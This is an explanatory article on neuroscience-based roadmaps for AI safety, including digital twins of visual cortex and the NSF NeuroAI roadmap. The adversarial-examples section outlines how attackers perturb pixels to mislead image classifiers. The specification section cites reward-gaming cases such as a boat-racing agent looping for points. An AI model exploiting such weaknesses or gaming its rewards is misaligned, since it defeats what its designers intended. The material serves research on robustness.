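# Neuroscience-based research roadmaps for AI safety since 2024

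## What brain research could offer AI safety, and the basic concepts

NeuroAI is research that moves ideas, data and methods between neuroscience and artificial intelligence. The exchange is decades old, but since 2024 a group of neuroscientists and funders has proposed using it to make AI systems safer. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) evaluates eight ways to do this, ranging from using neuroscientists' methods to analyse AI systems to simulating a whole brain. The roadmap covers technical safety, not law or policy, and focuses mainly on future AI agents, which are systems that act partly or wholly on their own.

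Brain research could help AI safety because brains already have abilities that engineers want in AI systems but do not know how to build in reliably. People cope with situations they have never met before. Someone who has never seen a pink elephant knows one on sight, because the mind can recombine colour and shape. People also explore unfamiliar places with some caution, work out what a speaker means from an imprecise sentence, and cooperate, often with strangers. Brains produce these abilities through their wiring and ways of learning, and researchers can record from brains and model them.

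Humans also wage war, favour their own group and fall for manipulation, so they are an imperfect model for safe AI. Mineault and colleagues accept this and propose copying only the robustness of human perception and the capacity for cooperation. Their plan works only if these traits are separable from the harmful ones. This is plausible for vision, since the visual system is an identifiable part of the brain with a measurable function. It is much less clear for cooperation, because the circuits behind loyalty to a friend may also produce hostility to an outsider.

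### Robustness, specification and assurance

The roadmap sorts safety problems under three headings that come from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini introduced them in September 2018, in the first post on the laboratory's safety blog (Vika, 2018, *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog*). Other researchers soon adopted the scheme. Krakovna (2019), in *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report*, describes a machine learning workshop that she and her co-organisers built around it.

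A system is robust if it responds safely to unexpected inputs. Most stop signs in a self-driving car's training images will be upright, red and in full view, but on the road some lean, some have stickers on them and some are held by crossing guards. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) gives stop signs as an example of a concept with a long tail, meaning many rare variants that no training set covers completely. A human driver who has never seen a bent stop sign will still stop at one. A robust system also detects its own uncertainty, so a car that can't identify a sign with confidence can at least slow down.

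Specification is the problem of stating the right goal. In *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, Rudner and Toner (2021) describe a robot that has to move a mug from one place to another. The designer wants the mug to arrive in reasonable time without it or anything else being broken. But the robot optimises whatever formula the designer writes down, perhaps one that favours keeping a distance from other objects and penalises slowness. In a boat-racing video game, a program rewarded for points earned the most by looping endlessly in a harbour, repeatedly setting itself on fire, and it never finished the race. Rudner and Toner also mention a captive dolphin in Mississippi whose trainers gave it fish for bringing them litter. It hid the litter in its pool and tore off small pieces to exchange for one fish at a time. The dolphin's brain had evolved rewards and still found a loophole, which is a reason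 for caution about trying to solve specification by borrowing the brain's own rewards.

Assurance means being able to check that a system works as intended. Engineers at Amazon built a tool that rated job applicants' résumés from one to five stars, training it on the résumés of people the company had already hired. They discovered only after several months that it gave lower ratings to résumés with phrases such as "women's chess club captain". Rudner and Toner use the case to illustrate bad specification, and the choice of target was a mistake of that kind. The delay in noticing was a failure of assurance, because a star rating doesn't show what it depends on. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out that machine learning has no guarantees comparable to those in aircraft engineering, where engineers can validate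 a design and guarantee a very low chance of failure.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly, often in a way people can't see, so that an AI system gets it wrong. Mineault and colleagues show a photograph of a chihuahua and a copy with an imperceptible change. ResNet-50, a widely used image-recognition network, confidently labels the copy a microwave.

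The attack combines many tiny changes to an image. An attacker with access to the network can calculate whether making each pixel slightly lighter or darker pushes the answer towards the wrong label, then shift every pixel slightly in that direction. ResNet-50 normally takes in pictures of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, about 150,000 numbers. Each change is too small to see, but together they all push the answer towards the wrong label. Attackers who cannot see inside a network can more slowly locate the boundary between two labels by submitting many variants of an image and comparing the answers. Researchers have found similar weaknesses in language models and in KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go at a superhuman level.

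Adversarial examples interest neuroscientists because human perception defines them. When a network labels a slightly altered picture of a dog "microwave", that is an error only because a person still sees a dog. Mineault and colleagues adopt an explanation that divides the patterns in a picture into robust and non-robust features. Both kinds predict the label equally well on ordinary pictures, but the non-robust ones stop predicting it after small changes to the picture. Training favours whatever predicts well, and since non-robust features are far more numerous, networks come to depend on them. On this account, evolution selected visual systems that rely on robust features. If so, recordings from those systems contain information about which features to trust, though experiments must still determine whether a network can learn it.

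### Architecture, loss function and learning rule

An artificial neural network consists of simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength, called weights. Its designers choose three things:

- The architecture is the layout: how many units there are, and which connect to which.
- The loss function is a score of how badly the network is doing, high when it performs poorly and low when it performs well.
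- The learning rule is the procedure for changing the weights so that the score falls.

Suppose a network $f_w$ with weights $w$ has to label $N$ pictures $x_i$ whose correct labels are $y_i$. A typical loss function averages the error $\ell$ over all the pictures:

$$L(w) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(f_w(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

The commonest learning rule, gradient descent, then repeats one step many times:

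$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\, \nabla_w L(w)$$

Here $\nabla_w L$ measures how much the loss would rise if each weight rose slightly, and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Someone making an adversarial example runs almost the same calculation, but keeps the weights fixed and changes the picture in the direction that increases the error. For a reinforcement learner, a system that learns by trial and error, a reward function takes the place of the loss, and the learner is trained to increase the reward.

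Richards and colleagues suggested in 2019 that neuroscientists could describe the brain in the same terms, and Mineault and colleagues build on their suggestion. In the brain, the architecture is which cells there are and how they connect. The learning rule is how experience strengthens or weakens synapses, the junctions between neurons. The loss function is what the brain gets better at as it learns. Training data, which for an animal means its experience, is often added as a fourth item, as in *Beyond the reducing valve*, a 2026 paper on altered states of consciousness.

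The loss function is particularly attractive for AI safety because it states a goal, which could in principle be transferred from brains to AI systems unchanged. Architecture and learning rules may depend heavily on whether the system is made of cells or silicon. Researchers can see the brain's wiring under a microscope, but they have to infer its loss function from behaviour and neural activity. In *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience*, Marblestone, Wayne and Kording (2016) hypothesised that the brain optimises many different cost functions (another name for loss functions), which differ between regions and change over development.

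### Marr's three levels

The vision scientist David Marr supplied the vocabulary for discussing how closely one needs to copy the brain. Marr (1982) distinguished three levels at which one can understand a machine that processes information, and explained them with a supermarket cash register.

The computational level describes what a machine does and why. A cash register adds rather than multiplies because addition fits what shoppers expect of a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the items doesn't matter, splitting the items into two piles doesn't change the total, and returning an item for a refund cancels its price. Together, these conditions define addition. The algorithmic level describes how the machine represents numbers and the steps it uses to combine them, such as writing them in Arabic numerals and adding from the right with carrying. The implementation level describes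 the physical parts that carry out the steps. A child with a pencil may follow the same algorithm that a register carries out with wires and transistors.

The levels constrain each other only loosely, so the eight proposals can take quite different approaches. Three work at the computational level. One would infer the brain's loss functions, and it belongs at this level because a loss function specifies a goal. Another would build better cognitive architectures by scaling up models that treat thinking as reasoning about probabilities. The third, an evolutionary curriculum, would train AI systems through stages modelled on the evolution of animals.

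Sensory digital twins, neural networks that learn to predict how recorded neurons respond to any stimulus, belong to the algorithmic level. So does fine-tuning AI systems on brain data, which pushes a network's internal representations towards the brain's. Biophysically detailed simulation, which would rebuild a brain from its wiring and the electrical properties of its cells, targets the implementation level. Embodied digital twins, which model a whole animal's brain activity, body and behaviour, span both levels. Mineault and colleagues assign no level to the eighth proposal, the use of neuroscience methods to interpret AI systems. It fits best at the algorithmic level because it aims to find the representations and steps inside a trained network.

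A detailed simulation is many years off and computationally wasteful, while a purely computational account may omit the detail that makes perception robust. Mineault and colleagues therefore want work on all the levels at once. Marr held that the study of neurons bears mostly on implementation, and that researchers should be extremely careful about inferring algorithms from it, particularly before they know what problem the system has to solve. He thought experiments on perception bear more directly on algorithms, because different algorithms fail in different ways. Several of the eight proposals rely on neural recordings to reveal representations, so they need to address his concern.

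### How researchers measure brain activity and wiring

Methods that resolve single neurons generally require opening the skull or altering genes, so most of their data come from animals. The methods that are safe for healthy volunteers combine the activity of large numbers of cells. This matters for the basic case that brain research can help AI safety, because language and large-scale cooperation are human abilities, and researchers see neurons less clearly in humans than in the animals they study. The figures below are orders of magnitude, and equipment varies.

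| Method | What it detects | Neurons | Time resolution | Subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electrodes such as Neuropixels | Electrical pulses of single neurons | Hundreds to a few thousand | Under a millisecond | Mostly animals, occasionally surgical patients |
| Calcium imaging | Light from single neurons as they fire | Thousands, up to about a million in mice | Tenths of a second | Animals |
| Implanted EEG | Summed voltage near each contact | Thousands or more per contact | Milliseconds | People with epilepsy |
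| EEG and MEG | Voltage or magnetic field at the head | Tens of thousands or more, acting together | Milliseconds | Mostly people |
| fMRI | Changes in blood oxygen | Hundreds of thousands per measured cube | Seconds | Mostly people |
| Electron microscopy | Wiring, down to single synapses | Every neuron in the sample | None: the tissue is dead | Mostly animals |

Neurons signal with electrical pulses, called spikes, that last about a millisecond. A Neuropixels probe is a silicon needle with hundreds of contacts along its length that pick up the spikes of nearby cells. In the survey by Mineault and colleagues, nine of the ten electrode studies that recorded the most neurons at once used Neuropixels probes with several needles.

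Calcium imaging measures neural activity indirectly. Calcium flows into a neuron when it fires, so researchers give animals a gene for a protein that glows when it binds calcium, and film the tissue through a microscope. The film shows where each cell is and covers far more cells than electrodes can, but the glow fades slowly and blurs rapid spikes together. Researchers can film a large proportion of all the neurons in a living *C. elegans* worm or larval zebrafish, but only a fraction of those in a mouse or monkey.

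In people, functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood supply that follow neural activity by several seconds. It covers the whole brain in cubes a few millimetres wide. Some fMRI projects, such as UK Biobank, scan many people briefly. Others, such as the Natural Scenes Dataset, scan a few people for a very long time, which is better for modelling an individual brain in detail. Electroencephalography (EEG) records the voltages that the brain's electrical currents produce on the scalp, and magnetoencephalography (MEG) records the magnetic fields that accompany the same currents. Both measure the timing of brain activity to the millisecond but locate it poorly, EEG more so because the skull smears the voltages.

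EEG electrodes give a sharper signal when surgeons place them inside the skull, which they do to find the source of a patient's seizures. The public archives that Mineault and colleagues surveyed hold around 100,000 hours of data, and implanted EEG from people makes up the largest share because recordings often run continuously for a week. However, the electrodes sit only where a patient's treatment requires them.

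Researchers use electron microscopy to measure the brain's structure. They cut preserved tissue into extremely thin slices, photograph each slice and trace every fibre from one image to the next to produce a connectome, a map of neurons and their connections. They have a complete connectome for *C. elegans*, which has roughly 300 neurons, and have mapped the fruit fly, which has about 130,000 neurons in its brain and 15,000 more in its nerve cord. When Mineault and colleagues wrote, no mammal had a whole-brain connectome. A connectome also doesn't show how neurons behave, so simulating a brain from its wiring requires separate measurements of their electrical and chemical properties.

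## From neuroscience-inspired AI to a safety roadmap

Researchers have long borrowed ideas from the brain, mostly to make machines more capable. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described the neuron as a logical gate, and Frank Rosenblatt later turned their model into a machine that could learn. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found that the visual cortex processes images in stages. Kunihiko Fukushima, and later Yann LeCun, copied that arrangement in convolutional networks, the family of image-recognition networks that includes ResNet-50. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Zador, Fellous and colleagues, 2026) presents the history of AI as a series of transfers like these.

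Some links between neuroscience and AI are weaker than others. Zador and colleagues also trace attention, the mechanism a language model uses to weigh how much each earlier word matters, to the way the cortex directs its resources to relevant inputs. But Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio introduced attention in 2014 to solve an engineering problem in translation programs, which had to squeeze each sentence, however long, into a list of numbers of fixed length. These historical links are the main evidence that brain research can shape AI, so it matters how often engineers would have found the same ideas without neuroscience.

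### Neuroscience as a source of capability

In *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Demis Hassabis and three colleagues at DeepMind argued that neuroscience and AI had drifted apart and would gain from working together again. They thought that studying brains could suggest new algorithms. DeepMind's Atari-playing program, for example, stored its past experiences and learned from them again later, an idea that came from theories of how the hippocampus, a structure essential for memory, replays recent events to the rest of the brain. They also thought that finding an existing algorithm in the brain would suggest it was worth pursuing. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto had devised a learning method driven by the gap between predicted and actual reward, and Wolfram Schultz found that dopamine neurons signal the same gap.

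Hassabis and colleagues valued neuroscience because it might lead to more intelligent machines. Their suggestion closest to safety was that researchers could use the tools of neuroscience to analyse AI systems, an idea that is now one of the roadmap's eight proposals.

The name "NeuroAI" came into use around this time. On a podcast from the neuroscience magazine The Transmitter (2024), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador recalled writing funding proposals about five years earlier for a programme at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory. His colleague Cat Donaldson found his phrase "the intersection of neuroscience and AI" clumsy, and they settled on "NeuroAI", though he didn't like it much at first.

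In 2022 Zador and more than twenty others, including LeCun and Bengio, proposed an embodied Turing test as a common goal for the field. Their paper, *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI*, was published the next year. In Alan Turing's original test, a judge exchanging typed messages tries to tell a machine from a person. In the embodied version, an artificial animal with a real or simulated body has to match the behaviour of a living one. An artificial beaver might have to build a dam, and an artificial squirrel to jump between trees. The group chose such skills because animals have been evolving perception and movement for over 500 million years, whereas language is recent and only humans have it.

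The embodied Turing test measures only competence. An artificial cat that passed it would hunt as well as a living cat, but a safety researcher would still have to find out what it was inclined to hunt. Mineault and colleagues still adopted the test as a target for their virtual animals, because a model that behaves like the animal in new situations must have captured some of what makes the animal robust.

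### Early proposals to make AI safe by studying brains

Meanwhile, a few researchers had considered brains as a route to AI safety. In 2008, the philosophers Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, wrote *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap*. They described how engineers might scan a particular brain in fine detail and turn the images into a software model faithful enough to behave as the original would.

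They were mostly concerned with whether emulating a person was feasible and what equipment it would need. The idea attracted people worried about AI because an emulation would start with the values of the person it copied, so nobody would have to write them down. This would avoid the specification problem only if the person were trustworthy and stayed so in very unusual circumstances, such as running much faster than everyone else or existing in thousands of copies.

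Gopal Sarma and Nick Hay looked for a way to use knowledge of the brain without copying a whole person. In *Mammalian Value Systems* (2017) they suggested that human values have three components: motives shared with other mammals, human thinking ability, and several thousand years of culture. They based the motives on the work of neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp, who identified emotional systems common to mammals, such as fear, care and play, in the older parts of the brain.

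Sarma and Hay wanted to use this knowledge as a starting assumption for machines that infer people's goals from their behaviour, because behaviour alone fits too many explanations. A machine that observes a parent running into the road after a toddler could infer that the parent wants to protect the child or wants to be in the road. If it already assumes that mammals look after their young, it needs far less evidence to choose the right explanation.

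They then considered whether the underlying science was reliable enough and, with Adam Safron, proposed an organised effort to replicate the neuropsychology findings on which such systems would depend. Their 2019 paper with Safron, *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety*, sets out a research programme with two parallel tracks. On the first, researchers would build increasingly complex simulations of simple animals, starting with the worm *C. elegans* and moving on to the fruit fly and the zebrafish. On the second, they would ground the goals of AI systems in the psychology and neuroscience of human motivation.

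Mineault and colleagues call this programme prescient, along with that of Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain's innate sources of reward. But Sarma, Hay and Safron were proposing research and had no experiments showing that a machine with mammalian assumptions would learn human values better. Panksepp's list also includes rage, so anyone who follows their approach has to decide which mammalian motives to leave out.

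### The 2024 roadmap

The roadmap brought these scattered proposals together with the much larger body of work on capability. Patrick Mineault, Niccolò Zanichelli and Joanne Peng wrote it at the Amaranth Foundation, a philanthropic organisation that funds longevity and neuroscience research, with co-authors from elsewhere. The November 2024 version had fourteen authors and seven proposals. The April 2025 revision added an evolutionary curriculum as an eighth proposal and Zador as a fifteenth author. Zador, Adam Marblestone and Andreas Tolias had also co-written the embodied Turing test paper.

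The co-authors come from universities (Yale, New York University and Stanford), two research institutes (the Allen Institute and Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory) and three non-profit organisations. Several were assessing approaches that their employers pursue. E11 Bio develops tools for mapping brain wiring, and Basis builds software for reasoning about probabilities. Convergent Research sets up focused research organisations, which are temporary teams that build one scientific tool or dataset. Mineault and colleagues recommend such teams for some of their projects. The co-authors know the technical obstacles well, but they also have reasons to think their approaches deserve funding. The draft's reviewers included Jan Leike, a prominent AI safety researcher, and neuroscientists such as Ed Boyden.

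Mineault and colleagues wrote for neuroscientists who might contribute to AI safety and need to know which technical directions are open to them, and for funders of AI safety work who want to know what researchers have done in neuroscience and what remains. Their intended readers do not include engineers at AI companies, who would have to adopt any results.

For each proposal, Mineault and colleagues went through four steps:

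1. Specify: describe the approach, and fill in the details where it exists only as a concept. Many of the proposals had appeared only in white papers, blog posts and short talks.
2. Evaluate impact: identify which safety risks it could reduce, with a preference for approaches that don't greatly increase what AI systems can do.
3. Evaluate feasibility: work out what it would take, including the tasks, the species, the brain areas, the recording equipment and the amount of data.
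4. Recommend: identify where research, tools or theory are missing.

The preference in the second step is hard to apply strictly. A car that recognises a bent stop sign is safer, but it is also a better product, and its maker may then send it onto more difficult roads. The roadmap's most concrete engineering proposals are for robustness, the safety goal that companies already have a commercial reason to pursue. Neuroscience adds most to safety here if it produces a kind of robustness that ordinary product development would miss.

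The table lists the roadmap's eight proposals and the safety problem that Mineault and colleagues assign to each. The proposals follow the roadmap's order, which runs roughly from concrete engineering to more conceptual ideas.

| Proposal | What researchers would do | Safety problem |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse-engineer sensory systems | Train networks to predict neural responses, then find and reuse what makes perception robust | Robustness |
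| Build embodied digital twins | Model an animal's brain activity and behaviour, and run the model in a virtual body | Simulation |
| Build biophysically detailed models | Simulate a brain from its wiring and measurements of its activity | Simulation |
| Develop better cognitive architectures | Scale up models that treat thinking as reasoning about probabilities | Simulation, assurance |
| Use brain data to fine-tune AI | Adjust AI systems so that their representations resemble human ones | Specification, robustness |
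| Build an evolutionary curriculum | Train AI through stages modelled on the evolution of animals | Specification |
| Infer the brain's loss functions | Work out from neural data and behaviour what the brain optimises | Specification |
| Use neuroscience methods for interpretability | Analyse AI systems with tools developed for brains | Assurance |

Mineault and colleagues add "simulation" to DeepMind's three headings of robustness, specification and assurance. They use it for proposals to emulate human minds together with everything about them that matters for safety, which would help with all three. The claims for these proposals are the most ambitious in the table and the hardest to check, since a partial simulation may lack the property that made the brain safe.

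### Copying selected properties of the brain

In a section titled "Are Humans Safe?", Mineault and colleagues reject the idea of copying a whole mind. Even someone as exemplary as Gandhi would be a doubtful template, because choosing him raises unsettled questions about identity and values. The copy could also go wrong if engineers reproduced some physical details incorrectly or gave it experiences unlike the original's. Identical twins, for example, have nearly the same genes but can lead very different lives.

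They prefer to identify particular good properties and reproduce those. This approach is attractive partly because the resulting systems might think in ways that people are used to dealing with. But people are used to dealing with others who are about as fast and clever as they are, who need sleep, and who can't be in two places at once. A system with human-like judgement and none of these restrictions would be less familiar than it seemed.

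Mineault and colleagues think selection is easiest at Marr's computational and algorithmic levels and may also be possible at the implementation level. Each level has its own difficulty.

At the computational level, researchers would choose among goals. If they found that a person's behaviour reflects separate rewards for food, company, status and the welfare of relatives, they could leave status out of an AI system by dropping one term from its reward function. But the rewards may depend on one another. Someone who cares about status also cares what others think of them, which may be part of why they keep promises. Researchers would have to test the edited set of rewards, because it would not have undergone natural selection.

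At the algorithmic level, researchers select what to copy by choosing which recordings to train on. If they record from a monkey's visual cortex while it looks at photographs, a network trained on the data can learn how that area represents objects, and has little opportunity to learn the monkey's aggression. Selective copying is easiest in cases like this. Cooperation is much harder to isolate, because scanning people while they behave generously doesn't let researchers pick out only the neurons involved in generosity.

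Embodied digital twins fall between the algorithmic and implementation levels, and leaving bad behaviour out of their training data creates a problem. A virtual animal trained only on recordings of calm behaviour would have no data on what the real animal does when frightened, so its behaviour in an emergency would be a guess. This would reduce robustness, which was the reason for modelling the animal.

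At the implementation level, researchers would reproduce the tissue first and select which traits to keep afterwards. A wiring diagram does not label the circuits for trust or cruelty. Mineault and colleagues hope that mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network's behaviour by finding the internal parts and steps that produce it, would let researchers understand and steer a simulated brain, though they acknowledge that this is speculative. But as they note in their chapter on interpretability, researchers have found it infeasible to remove unwanted behaviour from language models by deleting the units involved, because the models have redundant ways of producing it. Brains often recover functions after injury, so a simulated brain could well present the same problem.

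Selection therefore works best for perception at the algorithmic level, where the roadmap's first proposal belongs. It is least reliable for the "simulation" proposals, even though they promise the broadest benefits. If selection fails there, the result is a copy of a mind with all its faults, which Mineault and colleagues set out to avoid.

### The roadmap's recommendations

Mineault and colleagues conclude that a lack of data and tools makes some of the most promising uses of neuroscience for AI safety infeasible today. They estimate that the number of neurons researchers can record at once doubles every 5.2 years with electrodes and every 1.6 years with imaging. The computing power used in AI doubles every 6 to 10 months.

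They recommend five projects for coordinated work over the following seven years, in a national laboratory, a focused research organisation, a non-profit or an ambitious start-up:

- better neural interfaces, including electrodes that stay in place for long periods and ultrasound imaging of brain activity;
- large-scale recordings from animals and people during rich natural behaviour;
- virtual animals detailed enough to attempt the embodied Turing test, with environments that researchers could later expand into an evolutionary curriculum;
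- reconstruction of the circuits behind robust behaviour, including a simulation of the whole mouse cortex that treats each neuron as a single point;
- foundation models for neuroscience, which are large, general-purpose networks trained to predict neural activity across many species.

For electrodes, they set a goal of doubling the number of neurons recorded every two years, which they consider feasible with enough money and a concerted effort. Over seven years, that number would grow about elevenfold, compared with about two and a half times at the present rate. AI computing would grow more than three hundredfold even at the slower end of their estimate. The ratio between the two means little because neurons and computing power are different quantities, but the time scale is more of a concern. Zador and colleagues mention that some leaders in AI expect artificial general intelligence, meaning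 systems about as capable as people across most tasks, within a few years. If those leaders are right, the recommended tools would arrive after the systems they were meant to make safer.

Mineault and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that the tools are worth building anyway because they would speed up neuroscience and the development of treatments. A funder interested in medicine can accept this argument, but it gives a funder who cares only about AI safety a reason to expect others to pay for the tools and to spend safety money on something else.

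The remaining recommendations need no new institutions. Ordinary academic groups could try to improve robustness with neural data, develop better interpretability tools, and create benchmarks that measure how closely a network's representations match human ones. These projects can give results sooner, so they are a better early test of whether brain research helps with safety. Two of the eight proposals, inferring the brain's loss functions and improving cognitive architectures, appear in neither set of closing recommendations.

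The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) describes neuroscientists' disagreement over one of the five large projects, building foundation models that predict brain responses. They disagree about whether these models will help the field understand how brains work. A network can predict neurons' responses accurately and still be as hard to understand as the neurons. For safety, the disagreement matters most when researchers want to extract a principle from the model, and less when they only need its predictions as training data for another network.

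Mineault and colleagues also call for better theory, particularly about when robustness transfers from a brain to a model and how far researchers can trust a simulation outside the conditions they tested. Without such theory, it would be hard to tell whether an experiment failed because of too little data or a mistaken premise.

### The National Science Foundation's roadmap

US government agencies were also taking an interest in NeuroAI at the time, for broader reasons. The National Institutes of Health's BRAIN Initiative held a NeuroAI workshop on 12 and 13 November 2024, and on 27 August 2025 its director, John Ngai, introduced a "NeuroAI Innovation Domain" as part of its future plans, according to *The role of neuromorphic principles in the future of biomedicine and healthcare* (2026). That same day, the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds basic research, opened a three-day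 workshop for about seventy researchers and programme managers.

In January 2026, Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues published *NeuroAI and Beyond*, a long report on the NSF workshop. Zador, Jean-Marc Fellous and Terrence Sejnowski then led a shorter roadmap with the same main title, which they published in April and have since revised. Only Zador is an author of both this roadmap and the 2024 one.

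Where Mineault and colleagues began with safety problems, Zador and colleagues begin with three things that AI does worse than animals, and match each to principles from neuroscience:

- AI handles the physical world poorly. No existing robot can make an omelette in an unfamiliar kitchen. Animals manage such tasks because their bodies and brains evolved together, and because they learn by predicting the results of their own actions.
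- AI learns in a limited and fragile way. Most systems stop learning when training ends. Brains combine a hippocampus that learns quickly with a cortex that learns slowly, and use chemical signals such as dopamine to control when and how much to learn.
- AI is wasteful. Training a leading language model takes around 50 gigawatt-hours of electricity, while a brain runs on about 20 watts. Only a small fraction of neurons fire at any moment, and the brain stores and processes information in the same place.

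The NSF roadmap discusses safety mainly in relation to robots. Zador and colleagues point out that the body's control systems work in layers. The reflex that keeps a person's gaze steady when the head moves takes about 10 milliseconds, too fast to involve the cortex, and a slower system adjusts the reflex over hours or days, for instance when someone gets new glasses. They want robots to have a similar structure, with low-level controllers that engineers can mathematically prove safe and flexible, learned planning above them. Such a controller could limit the force of a robot's arm regardless of the planner's commands.

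That would provide aircraft-style assurance, which is rare in machine learning, but only for what the controller measures. A force limit can stop a robot from crushing someone's hand but not from giving them the wrong medicine. Many of the AI agents that worry Mineault and colleagues also have no body, so force limits would not apply to them.

The NSF researchers offer less on how to state the right goals. Zador and colleagues have a long-term aim, 10 to 20 years ahead, of robots that can learn the ethical and safety features of their own actions. They suggest giving the robots internal goals like those that teach a toddler to avoid hot stoves. Fellous and colleagues raise alignment directly in one short question, about whether knowledge of human biases could improve it. Their example is pathological altruism, in which people cause harm while trying to help, and they compare it to content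 moderation that overcorrects until its output becomes absurd.

Some of the NSF roadmap's goals could make AI harder to check. In the roadmap's April draft, Zador and colleagues acknowledge that continual learning poses new problems for certification and regulation. Engineers can test a frozen network before release and know that the customer will receive the same network, but a network that keeps learning may lose a safe behavior months after passing the test. The roadmap lists continual learning among the main capabilities it aims to provide, but gives only a few sentences to the safety research needed to go with it.

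The two roadmaps overlap most in their plans for simulated animals. Zador and colleagues consider a coarse model of the whole mouse brain, with about 70 million neurons, feasible within five years. They estimate ten years for a primate model and twenty for a human one. The mouse model would have about five hundred times as many neurons as the mapped fruit fly brain. Zador and colleagues caution that five-year projections in fast-moving fields tend to be optimistic.

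A roadmap built on capability gaps also dates quickly. The April draft has a heading that describes AI as unable to interact with the physical world. In the October 2026 draft, AI only "struggles" to do so, and the text mentions robots that walk over natural terrain and drones that race at champion level. Engineers achieved much of this with reinforcement learning in simulators. The 2024 roadmap has a similar weakness, because AI developers may solve some safety problems without neuroscience. The risk is smaller, though, because developers compete to close capability gaps and have weaker reasons to work on problems that customers don't notice.

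Neuroscientists now disagree about how much their field still contributes to AI. Two commentaries in The Transmitter defend its influence. One argues that citation records underestimate it, because people often carried ideas between the fields in person. The other cites the rising number of AI papers with ideas from neuroscience, and design choices in current AI tools that resemble supposed properties of the brain. Such resemblances are weak evidence of influence, as the history of attention shows.

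*Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (Sussillo, 2026) discusses how the two fields have diverged and where they could meet again. Sussillo, a computational neuroscientist who spent almost two decades at Google Brain and Meta Reality Labs, was another signatory of the embodied Turing test paper. In a caption to the interview, the magazine's editors suggest that AI may help neuroscience in the short term and that neuroscience may still reveal something useful to AI in the long term. If that order is right, brain research will benefit first, and the 2024 roadmap's seven-year schedule leaves little time for AI safety to benefit too.

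## Digital twins of sensory cortex

The roadmap's first proposal is to reverse-engineer the senses. Its main tool is the sensory digital twin, a model that predicts how neurons respond to stimuli. Once a twin is accurate, researchers can test it on far more pictures than they could show an animal. Most twins model vision, and many of those model the primary visual cortex (V1), where signals from the eyes first reach the cortex. Mineault and colleagues also cite twins for hearing in rats and ferrets, and for macaques' sense of body position.

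The primary visual cortex (V1) is one of the best understood areas of the brain, yet the neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field estimated that researchers still did not know what 85% of it was doing. Its neurons combine their inputs in complicated ways, many of them seldom fire, and electrodes miss others altogether. Researchers who build digital twins use much larger recordings, and they train models to describe the neurons instead of writing a description by hand.

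### How researchers build a twin

In a typical experiment, a mouse views photographs or film with its head held still above a treadmill. A microscope records calcium signals from thousands of neurons in its visual cortex while a camera tracks its eye. The resulting dataset pairs each stimulus with the responses it produced.

The network that learns from these pairs has two main parts. The core, which all the neurons share, turns each picture into a set of features, such as edges at particular angles. The readout gives each neuron its own weights on those features. If $\phi_k(x)$ is the strength of feature $k$ in picture $x$, the twin predicts the response of neuron $n$ as

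$$\hat r_n(x) = \sum_k w_{nk}\,\phi_k(x)$$

A neuron that prefers upright edges would get large weights on the upright-edge features and weights near zero on the rest. Training adjusts the core and all the weights together to minimize the error between the predictions and the recordings. Many twins also use the animal's eye position and pupil size as inputs, because the same film produces different responses in a drowsy mouse and an alert one.

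Researchers then test the twin on stimuli left out of its training data. Even a perfect twin would make errors, because a neuron responds somewhat differently each time the same stimulus is shown. By repeating each stimulus, researchers can estimate how much of the variation in a neuron's responses depends on the stimulus. The fraction of explainable variance explained (FEVE) is the share of this variation that the twin predicts. A score of 1 means the twin predicts all of it, and 0 means it does no better than guessing the neuron's average response every time.

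The core is more valuable for AI safety than the readouts because a good core summarises how a whole area transforms what the animal sees, while each readout describes one cell in one animal. Ideally, the core would also work for unrecorded neurons, including those in other animals and perhaps other species.

### How much recording a twin needs

Mineault and colleagues collected results from ten studies of mouse V1, macaque V1 and macaque V4, an area further along the visual pathway. They converted the scores to FEVE and plotted them against the total recording time $t$. In all three areas the points followed an S-shaped curve:

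$$\text{FEVE} = \sigma(a \log t + c), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The constant $a$ sets how steeply accuracy rises with more recording, and $c$ sets how much recording is needed before accuracy starts to rise. Extending the curves to a FEVE of 0.8 gave projected recording times of about 3 hours for macaque V1, 8 hours for mouse V1 and 26 hours for macaque V4. A Neuropixels session lasts at most 3 to 4 hours. The macaque V1 recording would therefore fit into one session, but V4 would need electrodes that stay in place for days, or imaging that can track the same cells from one day to the next.

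These projections describe a best case. The studies trained and tested their twins on the same kind of material, mostly still photographs. They also prepared their data in different ways, and where a study reported only a correlation, Mineault and colleagues squared it to approximate FEVE. Testing on material similar to the training data is the most serious limitation for safety, because robustness concerns inputs that differ from that data.

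The S-shape surprised Mineault and colleagues, so they looked for a simple case that would produce it. Suppose a neuron's response is a weighted sum of $M$ features plus random noise with variance $s^2$, and researchers estimate the weights from $N$ observations. Then, approximately,

$$\text{FEVE} \approx \frac{N}{N + M s^2} = \sigma(\log N - \log M - \log s^2)$$

This is the same curve with natural logarithms and a slope of 1. The twin captures half the explainable variance when $N = Ms^2$, so doubling the number of weights per neuron, $M$, doubles the recording needed to do this. Doubling the noise term, $s^2$, has the same effect, so a clean recording can be as useful as a noisy one several times as long.

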